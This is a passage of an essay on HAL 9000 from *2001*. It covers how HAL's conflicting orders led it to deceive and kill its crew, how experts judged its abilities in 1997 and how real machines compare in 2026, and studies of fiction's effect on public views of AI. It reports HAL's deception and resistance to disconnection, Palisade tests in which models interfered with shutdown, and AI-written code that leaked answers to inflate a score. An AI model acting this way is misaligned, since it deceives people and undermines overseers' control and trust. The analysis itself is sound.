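While the crew are alive, the first two instructions conflict. Once they are dead, HAL has nobody to deceive and can obey all three. A very simple program with the same instructions and no rule against killing could find this solution. The fault is therefore in the instructions, and HAL does not have to be more intelligent than anyone to act on them. It needs some skill to carry out the killings, but it is so dangerous because it controls the pods and the air supply. A wiser machine might have asked Mission Control for permission to tell the crew.

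HAL's case differs a little from those Wiener worried about, in which somebody gives a machine one badly chosen aim. Each of HAL's instructions is reasonable by itself. People other than HAL's builders added the order for secrecy, so even careful testing by the builders could have missed the problem.

At the start of 2001, eWeek's *Getting Down to the Truth* pointed out that no real computer could have had HAL's breakdown, because computers didn't care about telling the truth and would repeat whatever falsehood someone had last given them. Builders now train language models to be honest, but dishonesty was still among the failures that Chen and colleagues assigned their agents to correct in 2026.

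### Minsky, Good and HAL's builders

Kubrick consulted two of the most optimistic researchers of the time. I. J. Good, who had published his argument about an intelligence explosion in 1965, advised him on computers, and Marvin Minsky visited the set in England. Clarke wrote both men into the novel, where they discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains with a learning program. Nobody knows the details of the resulting brains, which would be "millions of times too complex for human understanding". The novel's HAL is therefore a trained machine that its builders cannot explain. This was a good guess in 1968, when most of the field was writing rules by hand.

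Minsky's contribution to HAL itself is less clear. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalls Kubrick asking whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He says he told Kubrick that their voices would be very good but that they would not understand much of what they said. That was correct, though he was recalling it in 2011, ten years after the date had passed. He also told Web of Stories that Kubrick would not reveal the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. His most definite contribution was to the mechanical hands of the film's pods. In *I created part of 2001*, he says that he sketched them on the back of an envelope and that Kubrick built them exactly as drawn. David Stork, an engineer who has written a great deal about HAL, nevertheless thinks that only Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's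 vision of computing.

HAL mentions an instructor, Mr Langley, who taught it to sing, but the film shows none of its builders, so viewers can compare HAL only with the crew. According to the novel, as quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, HAL can do most of what a human brain does, but "with far greater speed and reliability". This claim does not put HAL ahead of people in judgement, so HAL resembles the machine that thinks as its builder does, only faster. HAL also loses to Bowman because it does not expect him to come through an airlock without a helmet.

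### The experts' audit of 1997

In January 1997, MIT Press marked the novel's date by publishing *HAL's Legacy*, a collection edited by Stork in which specialists compared HAL's abilities with those of real computers. *HAL Origins* reproduces Stork's introduction and two of the chapters, one by Murray Campbell of IBM's Deep Blue team and one by Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold speech-recognition software. The contributors broadly agreed that nothing in principle prevents people from building artificial intelligence, but Stork saw no chance of anything like HAL by 2001.

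Chess is the clearest case of HAL outdoing a person. Poole resigns without checking whether HAL has really beaten him, and Campbell, who had watched many amateurs lose to computers, found this very realistic. In the novel, HAL could win every game, but its programmers set it to win only half because losing every time would hurt the crew's morale.

Campbell also studied how HAL plays. Early in the game, HAL chooses a move that is not the best available but sets a trap for Poole. Deep Blue would not have done this, because it assumed its opponent would always find the best reply. For example, a safe move might lead to a position worth +1, while a trap leads to −1 if the opponent sees it and +9 if he does not. A program that assumes the best reply plays the safe move. A player who thinks there is an 80% chance the opponent will miss the trap expects 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7 from it, so he sets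 it. HAL also overlooks a checkmate that Deep Blue would have found, one move shorter than the one HAL plays.

Campbell took these as signs that HAL plays as people do and understands how they think. But Kubrick had copied the moves from a game between two little-known players in Hamburg in 1913, as Campbell acknowledged, so we can learn little from them about how a machine like HAL would work. HAL, playing Black, also makes an error when announcing the checkmate. It says "Queen to Bishop Three" instead of "Queen to Bishop Six". In the notation it uses, each player counts the rows from his own side of the board, so White's third row is Black's sixth. Campbell could not tell whether Kubrick meant the error as an early hint that HAL makes mistakes.

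The book predicted that a computer would soon become the world's best chess player. But Campbell thought that strong human players would have a chance until computers could reason. Four months later, his own machine beat Kasparov in a match.

#### Listening, speaking and lip-reading

HAL understands speech about as well as a person does. Kurzweil compared HAL with commercial products on three features, all of which HAL has: a large vocabulary, the ability to understand strangers, and the ability to follow speech without pauses between words. In 1991 a buyer could get a product with any one of these features, and by 1997 with any two.

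Kurzweil tested his own program on the film's soundtrack. The program had no earlier samples of Bowman's voice, but it correctly picked out "Sure" and "No, not at all" from a vocabulary of 40,000 words. It also recognised the word "HAL" five times in a row as Bowman grew more desperate. Kurzweil concluded that, apart from the need for pauses, computer speech recognition already matched HAL's. This was generous, because he had used only a few short phrases and had trained the program on two of them beforehand. Laboratory systems for continuous business English got about 97% of words right. At that rate, if errors are independent, a system gets every word of a ten-word sentence right only about 74% of the time.

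Press expectations of speech recognition had risen quickly. In July 1991, The Christian Science Monitor's *Baby Steps for Speech Recognition* called HAL's understanding of speech "probably a pipe dream" for 2001. By 1997, Garfinkel thought computers would recognise speech as well as HAL by 2001. He also reported that AT&T had needed more than 40 years of research to recognise six words and phrases, including "collect" and "operator", over the telephone. The resulting system was saving the company about $150 million a year.

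HAL also speaks only as well as a human, because its voice is that of the actor Douglas Rain, who recorded the part in a day and a half. Kubrick wanted a flat delivery, but Rain still varied his pitch and timing slightly because he understood the lines. Speech synthesisers of the 1990s could not determine which words to stress, and they sounded mechanical when they went beyond a fixed stock of phrases. Garfinkel expected real improvement to take about five years.

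HAL reads lips better than most people can. Clarke thought the lip-reading scene implausible, but Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect. Researchers disagreed about whether even people can lip-read without other clues. Garfinkel quotes a philosophy professor who did not realise that a student was deaf until he turned away from her in mid-sentence. He also quotes a psychologist who tested people known for lip-reading and found that many missed a lot. Stork's system combined sound and sight, which helps with pairs such as "me" and "knee" that sound alike but look different on the lips. It did better than sound alone in noisy rooms but was far less capable than HAL. Garfinkel thought computers might get the gist of a silent conversation within ten years.

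#### Seeing, planning and feeling

When Bowman shows HAL his sketches, HAL has to ask him to hold one closer, but then recognises a sleeping astronaut in it and tells Bowman that his drawing has improved. A friend could have done the same. Computers in 1997 could do parts of this. Face recognition was about 90% accurate, and one program could match a face to a line drawing. But the roboticist Takeo Kanade told Garfinkel that he could write a program to spot one particular helmet, though not helmets in general. Stork suspected that describing an arbitrary scene would be among the last mental tasks computers learned to do well.

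Stork thought that HAL, like real programs of the time, was "not particularly good" at planning, which he describes as finding intermediate goals and anticipating obstacles. Real programs had trouble even with stacking blocks in a simplified world. This view of HAL fits the plot, in which HAL turns a small mistake into a disaster that ends with its own disconnection.

HAL runs the ship better than a person could, because nobody could watch every system for eighteen months without sleep. Real computers were also closer to this ability than to many of HAL's others. Onboard computers had largely guided the two Voyager probes past the outer planets. According to Stork's book, engineers could make hardware reliable enough for a long mission but knew less about how to make reliable software.

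HAL's emotions are the hardest ability to assess. The characters do not know whether HAL feels anything or was only programmed to seem emotional so that people would find it easy to talk to. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether HAL could be to blame for the deaths. His test concerns higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs and wishes about other minds' beliefs and wishes. When HAL tells Bowman that it wants to help him, it is trying to change what he believes about its intentions. Dennett thinks HAL passes this part of the test. That makes HAL roughly equal to an adult in this respect, since most people can tell a self-serving lie.

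HAL is better than people at chess, lip-reading and sustaining attention, and about as good or slightly worse at everything else. Its builders, as a team, would probably understand more about spacecraft and computers than HAL shows any sign of knowing. Nothing in the story suggests that HAL could design a better version of itself. HAL represents general intelligence at about the human level, not superintelligence.

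### What was missing in 1997

The contributors to the book thought HAL's ability to understand what people mean was the furthest from being achieved. Viewers hardly notice this ability because HAL uses it in every scene. Kurzweil cites a 1963 program that found four meanings in "Time flies like an arrow". One was an order to measure how fast flies go, the way an arrow would, and another was that insects called time flies are fond of arrows. People reject these readings because of what they know about flies and arrows.

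Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project aimed to write down common-sense knowledge, told Garfinkel that HAL would need facts as basic as "Once you are dead, you stay dead." Cyc by then contained about two million entries. It could work out that Fred is flying in "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zürich," but that the planes are flying in "Fred saw the planes flying over Zürich." Lenat hoped that by 2001 it would be learning by itself and making discoveries. Garfinkel was less hopeful and estimated that machines would take 10 to 30 years, until between 2007 and 2027, to understand language and the world.

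The experts agreed that computers lacked understanding but disagreed about how to supply it. Minsky blamed researchers for turning to practical problems such as chess before they had worked out the general principles of learning and reasoning. Lenat wanted to enter more facts by hand. Kurzweil proposed scanning a human brain and copying its design. None of them proposed training a very large network to predict text, the method that eventually worked best.

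They also disagreed about hardware. Stork thought that a few hundred supercomputers would be enough for HAL. Kurzweil thought that computers were still far too slow, and calculated the brain's power as follows:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 20 million billion calculations a second.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion calculations per second, ten million times as many as the two billion that the best specialised machines of 1997 managed. He expected computers to close the gap by around 2020. Such estimates are rough, and Kurzweil's is 200 times Moravec's, but about twenty of today's specialised AI processors would reach even the higher figure.

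In *HAL Isn't Here?* (1997), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram disagreed with the usual view that technology had progressed too slowly to produce HAL. He told guests at HAL's birthday party in Illinois that the computer's absence was "basically just an accident" and could have gone either way. This is hard to reconcile with later events, because the methods that produced fluent machines needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1997.

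In late 2000, weeks before the year in the film's title, Scientific American reported on a conference at Carnegie Mellon University where most speakers still expected machines to match or surpass human reasoning within 50 years. Kurzweil's estimate was 2030. Raj Reddy, who founded the university's robotics institute, thought society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. Investors have since spent hundreds of billions on AI, though mostly on software and computers rather than robots.

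### HAL's abilities in 2026

| Ability | HAL compared with people | Verdict in 1997 | Real machines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | Matches them | Near, probably by 2001 | Phones and chatbots follow continuous speech from strangers |
| Speaking naturally | Matches them | About five years away | Synthetic voices can pass for human ones |
| Lip-reading | Exceeds most people | The gist within ten years, perhaps never perfect | Better than a professional in at least one test, but still unreliable |
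| Chess | Exceeds them | Near | Far better than any person |
| Understanding and common sense | Matches them | 10 to 30 years away | Close to human in conversation, though Mollick finds it uneven |
| Planning | Matches them at best | Remote | METR's figure in May was software tasks of about three hours, with 80% success |
| Running a ship | Exceeds them in attention | Hardware near, software harder | Routine flight is automatic, but Hong found no model that met an employee's standard on any office task |
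| Judging drawings | Matches them | Separate skills near, general vision remote | Models can describe and criticise pictures, but Hong found that they prefer their own work to better human work |
| Emotion | Seems to match them | Unsettled | Models express it convincingly, but nobody has an agreed test for whether they feel it |

In 2016, a lip-reading program from Oxford University and DeepMind transcribed silent clips of BBC television. It got about 47% of the words right, compared with about 12% for a professional lip-reader. Later programs have done better. Clarke was therefore wrong that the lips carry too little information. However, a machine that misses words could easily misunderstand a conversation like the one HAL lip-reads, in which two men discuss whether to switch it off.

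Experts in 1997 were about right on speech and too cautious about chess. Their longest estimates were for understanding language and describing scenes. Garfinkel's range of 10 to 30 years was accurate, since chatbots that could hold a general conversation arrived in 2022. A current language model can explain why mountains don't fly over Zürich and discuss a sketch with the person who drew it.

Running the ship now looks like the harder part of HAL's job, at least when something unexpected happens. At METR's 80% success rate, a model would complete eight three-hour tasks in a row, one day's work, only about 17% of the time, and HAL's voyage lasts eighteen months. This comparison is rough because METR measures difficult software work, while most of a ship's work is routine. Engineers already leave that work to conventional programs, which are much more reliable because they do much less. No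 real machine yet combines that reliability with HAL's ability to talk, see and decide how to handle a new problem.

Peter Cochrane, a former head of technology at BT, predicted in about 2011 that a real HAL would arrive within 15 years. Computers that people can talk to arrived several years before that deadline, but nobody has yet given one sole control of a crew's air supply.

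## How HAL affects what people expect

HAL has a name, a voice and a red eye, and viewers of *2001* get to know it much as they would a person. Many of them saw the film long before they could talk to a real machine, so HAL may have shaped what they expect of one. Some of the conclusions a viewer is likely to draw from HAL hold for real systems, but most don't.

### HAL's lessons and real machines

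HAL seems to be one individual in one place, although the film also has an identical computer on Earth that disagrees with HAL about the AE-35 unit. A language model is a file of numbers, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, each in a separate conversation. For example, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Copies can behave quite differently because they receive different instructions and usually choose their words partly at random. An alarming remark by one copy is therefore weaker evidence about the others than a remark by HAL is about HAL. However, copies share their flaws, so thousands of them may make the same mistake on the same day.

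HAL plays chess, says it is afraid and fights for its life, which makes intelligence, feelings and a wish to survive seem inseparable. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero are good evidence that intelligence can exist without the other two. Both were far better at their games than HAL is at chess, and neither showed any sign of caring whether someone switched it off. Language models do talk about feelings, but they learned to talk from people who have feelings, and would probably talk about them whether or not they felt anything.

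HAL's wish to survive is harder to dismiss, because a machine could resist being switched off just to finish a task, without fearing death. In October 2025 the Guardian opened a news report with HAL's plot against the astronauts, then turned to tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In these artificial tests, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told that they would never run again. The comparison with HAL fairly describes the models' behaviour but doesn't explain it, and Palisade had no firm explanation either. The models may have been trying to finish their task, misunderstanding an instruction, or imitating stories like HAL's, which are common in the text they learn from.

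HAL never raises its voice, so viewers learn to hear menace in politeness. A real model's tone is almost useless as a warning, because builders train models to be polite whatever they are doing. When AI-written code in Yang's experiments gave a network the answers it was supposed to predict, the only symptom was an excellent score, so someone listening for menace would have missed the problem.

Early in the film HAL tells an interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. After one apparent error the astronauts plan to disconnect it, as if a machine must be either infallible or broken. Suppose HAL makes two important judgements a day and gets 99.9% of them right. Over eighteen months it makes about 1,100 judgements, and the chance of at least one error is

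1 − 0.999¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

We should expect even a very good machine to make a single mistake. The astronauts had more reason to worry that HAL blamed the discrepancy on human error and would not consider that it might be wrong.

Bowman ends the danger by pulling HAL's modules out of a wall. The company that runs a model can stop it more easily, but a user who closes a chatbot's window ends only one conversation. If the builder has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, anybody may have a copy, and there is no way to switch off every copy. Switching a machine off can also harm people who rely on it, as Bowman relies on HAL to run his ship. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" is about this problem. In it, humanity depends on a worldwide machine and worships it until it fails.

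### Stories, newspapers and public opinion

Forster's machine has no humanlike body. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) places it in a notable group of stories about disembodied AI, along with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines govern society. The report, from Britain's national academy of sciences and a Cambridge research centre, draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts. It says English-language stories about AI are mostly extreme, either utopian or dystopian, and full of humanlike robots, partly because films need actors and a perfect world makes a dull plot. The British press usually illustrates AI safety with the Terminator, while Japan's most familiar intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

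The Royal Society argues that such stories can distort funding and regulation, and draw attention away from problems that are harder to dramatise, such as biased decisions. It also mentions a benefit, which is that some workshop participants thought public fear of nuclear power had helped make nuclear engineers careful. These are informed opinions, and the workshops did not measure whether any story had changed anyone's mind.

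One way to look for HAL's effect on expectations is to track newspaper coverage. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They paid people to label over 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of machines more than tripled after the 1980s.

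That increase is less certain than it sounds. The labellers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, and a paragraph counted if just one of its three labellers saw that fear in it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were wrongly included.

The timing doesn't show whether films caused the fear either. The newspaper's "science fiction" keyword was most closely associated with AI in the early 1990s, well before the fear became common, although mentions of AI in fiction grew over the whole period. Machine learning made real progress in the same years that the fear became common, and that progress could explain the fear just as well.

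Surveys are closer to what the public thinks. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, questioned 1,078 people in the UK about eight common ideas of what AI might do. One was that computers might become more powerful than people:

- 44% had heard the idea in the media or in conversation;
- 30% thought it likely to come true, and 16% thought it unlikely;
- 45% were concerned about it, and 7% were excited.

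In the survey, 30% of respondents were concerned about an AI that might become "the perfect friend", always ready to listen, and only 11% were excited. Hardly anyone seems to have had HAL in mind, though unease about a helpful companion would suit HAL. When asked to describe AI to a friend, only 14 people mentioned fiction. They named Steven Spielberg's *AI: Artificial Intelligence* most often, and other titles included *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*, but none of them named *2001*.

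Cave and colleagues did not ask which films people had seen, so their survey cannot link anyone's opinion to a film. One result suggests that people can see an image without picking up the idea behind it. Respondents with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of machines overtaking people, at 39% compared with 47%. This surprised the researchers, because tabloid newspapers often print pictures of the Terminator.

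### People who have seen *2001*

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, collected rare data on HAL's film, *2001*. They asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their attitudes to robots with a standard questionnaire. Having seen *2001* made no significant difference to those attitudes. People who had seen more of the films, including the frightening ones, tended to like robots better, but the number of films seen accounted for only about 8% of the variation in attitudes. People who already like robots presumably watch more films about them, so the films may not have caused the difference.

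The sample was also unusual. Nearly half of the participants were at a London event built around *Blade Runner*, where they answered the questions before entering a room with a real robot. Riek and colleagues did not ask how long ago people had seen each film, and someone who saw *2001* as a child may remember little of it.

*Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E* were associated with more positive attitudes. *Moon* and *Wall-E* both borrow from HAL. *Moon* has a soft-voiced computer that seems sinister but turns out to be helpful, and the spaceship in *Wall-E* has a red-eyed autopilot with secret orders. Many people therefore know something like HAL without having seen *2001*, and a study that compares people who have and haven't seen the film would miss this influence.

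In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) showed a clip from *2001* to small discussion groups, and then in 2020 surveyed 1,222 Americans about particular films, series and games, and about how entertainment in general portrays AI. People who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically were more likely to imagine machines as emotional partners or as agents of an apocalypse. This could be because films persuaded them, or because people who already expect an apocalypse find such films realistic. Most respondents thought AI could replace human jobs, but few thought it could feel emotion, so HAL does not seem to have convinced most Americans that intelligent machines have feelings.

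### Experiments

Researchers can separate these explanations by deciding at random who sees or thinks about a film. In an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked half the sample about science-fiction films, including some with killer robots, before asking about autonomous weapons, and asked the other half the same questions in reverse order.

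Reminding people of the films had no significant effect on their opinions overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after a reminder. But Carpenter and Young did not control how much science fiction people had watched, so something else the fans had in common may explain their greater opposition. The experiment also tested only the effect of a reminder, and the films may have influenced people's opinions years earlier.

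In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a full film, either *Robot and Frank*, about an old thief and his robot carer, or one about time travel with no robots. Those who saw the robot film rated their idea of what such robots could do as clearer, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. They were not significantly more willing to use such a robot, but with so few students, the experiment could not rule out an effect on willingness of up to about two-thirds of a point.

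Appel and colleagues did not question the students before the film, so they could compare the two groups but not track how any one student's views changed. The robot in their film is also likeable, and they accept that a story about a dangerous machine might have had a more negative effect. Fiction can affect opinions on other subjects. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris report striking effects of dystopian stories on political attitudes across three experiments.

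A likely reason for the weak results on AI is that people treat films as a source of images, not as forecasts. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and asked separately what they really expected.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it anyway. When describing a bad future, some just gave a title, such as *The Matrix*, and assumed the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of a good future were much vaguer and often involved little more than robots doing the housework. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they put its worst outcomes 100 to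 200 years away. A few found the films so one-sided that they became more positive about AI.

After ChatGPT came out, students relied less on films and more on their own experience. Some thought using the program had shown them that the films exaggerated, while others thought its fluency made the films more believable. A small group of students in one city gave these accounts of what had influenced them, so the accounts are better evidence of how people use films than of how much films change their minds.

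| Study | HAL or fiction in general? | Cause or association? |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Society | Fiction and news in general | Neither; expert opinion |
| Fast and Horvitz | News coverage of AI | Neither; a trend over time |
| Cave and colleagues | Common ideas about AI | Neither; what people had heard and felt |
| Riek and colleagues | 12 films, with a separate result for *2001* | Association |
| Nader and colleagues | Films, television and games | Association |
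| Carpenter and Young, in Good Authority | Science fiction, including killer robots | Cause for the reminder, association for being a fan |
| Appel and colleagues | One film with a friendly robot | Cause |
| Vicsek and Pinter | Science fiction in general | Neither; people's own accounts |

None of these studies shows that HAL changed what anyone thinks about AI. Researchers could test this directly by questioning people, showing *2001* to a randomly chosen half, and questioning everyone again, but it would be hard to find adults who had never come across HAL.

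### HAL as proof of hype

People on both sides of arguments about AI use HAL as an example. Sceptics point out that leading researchers advised Kubrick, yet by 2001 nobody had built anything like HAL. This is reasonable evidence that people in the 1960s expected too much too soon, though the researchers' own missed forecasts are better evidence. HAL is a poor record of what the researchers believed, since Minsky recalled expecting real computers to understand much less than Kubrick's plot required.

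The lack of a machine like HAL in 2001 is even weaker evidence about what machines can ever do. The film also shows a base on the Moon and a crewed voyage to Jupiter. We still have neither, largely because governments were unwilling to pay for them, but hardly anyone concludes that they are impossible. A date can pass because a project was too hard, because nobody funded it, or because the date was only chosen to suit a story.

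The argument has also become weaker, because someone who decided in 2001 that a computer able to hold a conversation was a fantasy would have been wrong by 2022. People still bring up old disappointments, however. Complaints in the New York Times that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, and Fast and Horvitz noticed that many later articles on the subject looked back at earlier failures. A sceptic today would have a stronger case by citing things current machines still do badly, such as working reliably for months without supervision, than by citing a date from a film.

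### HAL as a machine with conflicting instructions

Other people cite HAL as an early depiction of a machine that does harm because its instructions conflict. They rely on Clarke's explanation in his novel *2010*, published 14 years after the film, that HAL could be truthful, keep its secret and complete the mission once the crew were dead.

Clarke decided what HAL would do, so the story isn't evidence that a real machine would do the same, but it is useful as a puzzle that anyone can check. The obvious fix is to add a fourth instruction, ranked above the others, never to kill or injure anyone. HAL could still put Bowman and Poole into hibernation, where three of the crew already are, and continue the mission without hurting anyone or deceiving anyone awake. The two men would probably object, but no instruction mentions their consent. Builders could add a rule about consent too, and the exercise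 gives a fair idea of how hard it is to list everything people care about.

HAL is a less typical example of how instructions conflict in practice. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to keep next week's sale secret, and a customer asks whether prices are about to fall. The chatbot's builder has trained it to be honest, but it can follow both instructions by saying that it can't discuss future prices. Developers train models to decline in this way, and to give some people's instructions priority over others'. When this fails, the model usually gives a false answer or reveals the secret. A disaster like HAL's also requires a machine that plans well, controls something vital and acts without anyone checking it.

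HAL makes the problem easy to remember, but Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may take a real concern about AI less seriously because it resembles the plot of a film. Wiener's bottle factory is a less exciting example of a badly instructed machine, but people are unlikely to reject it as science fiction.
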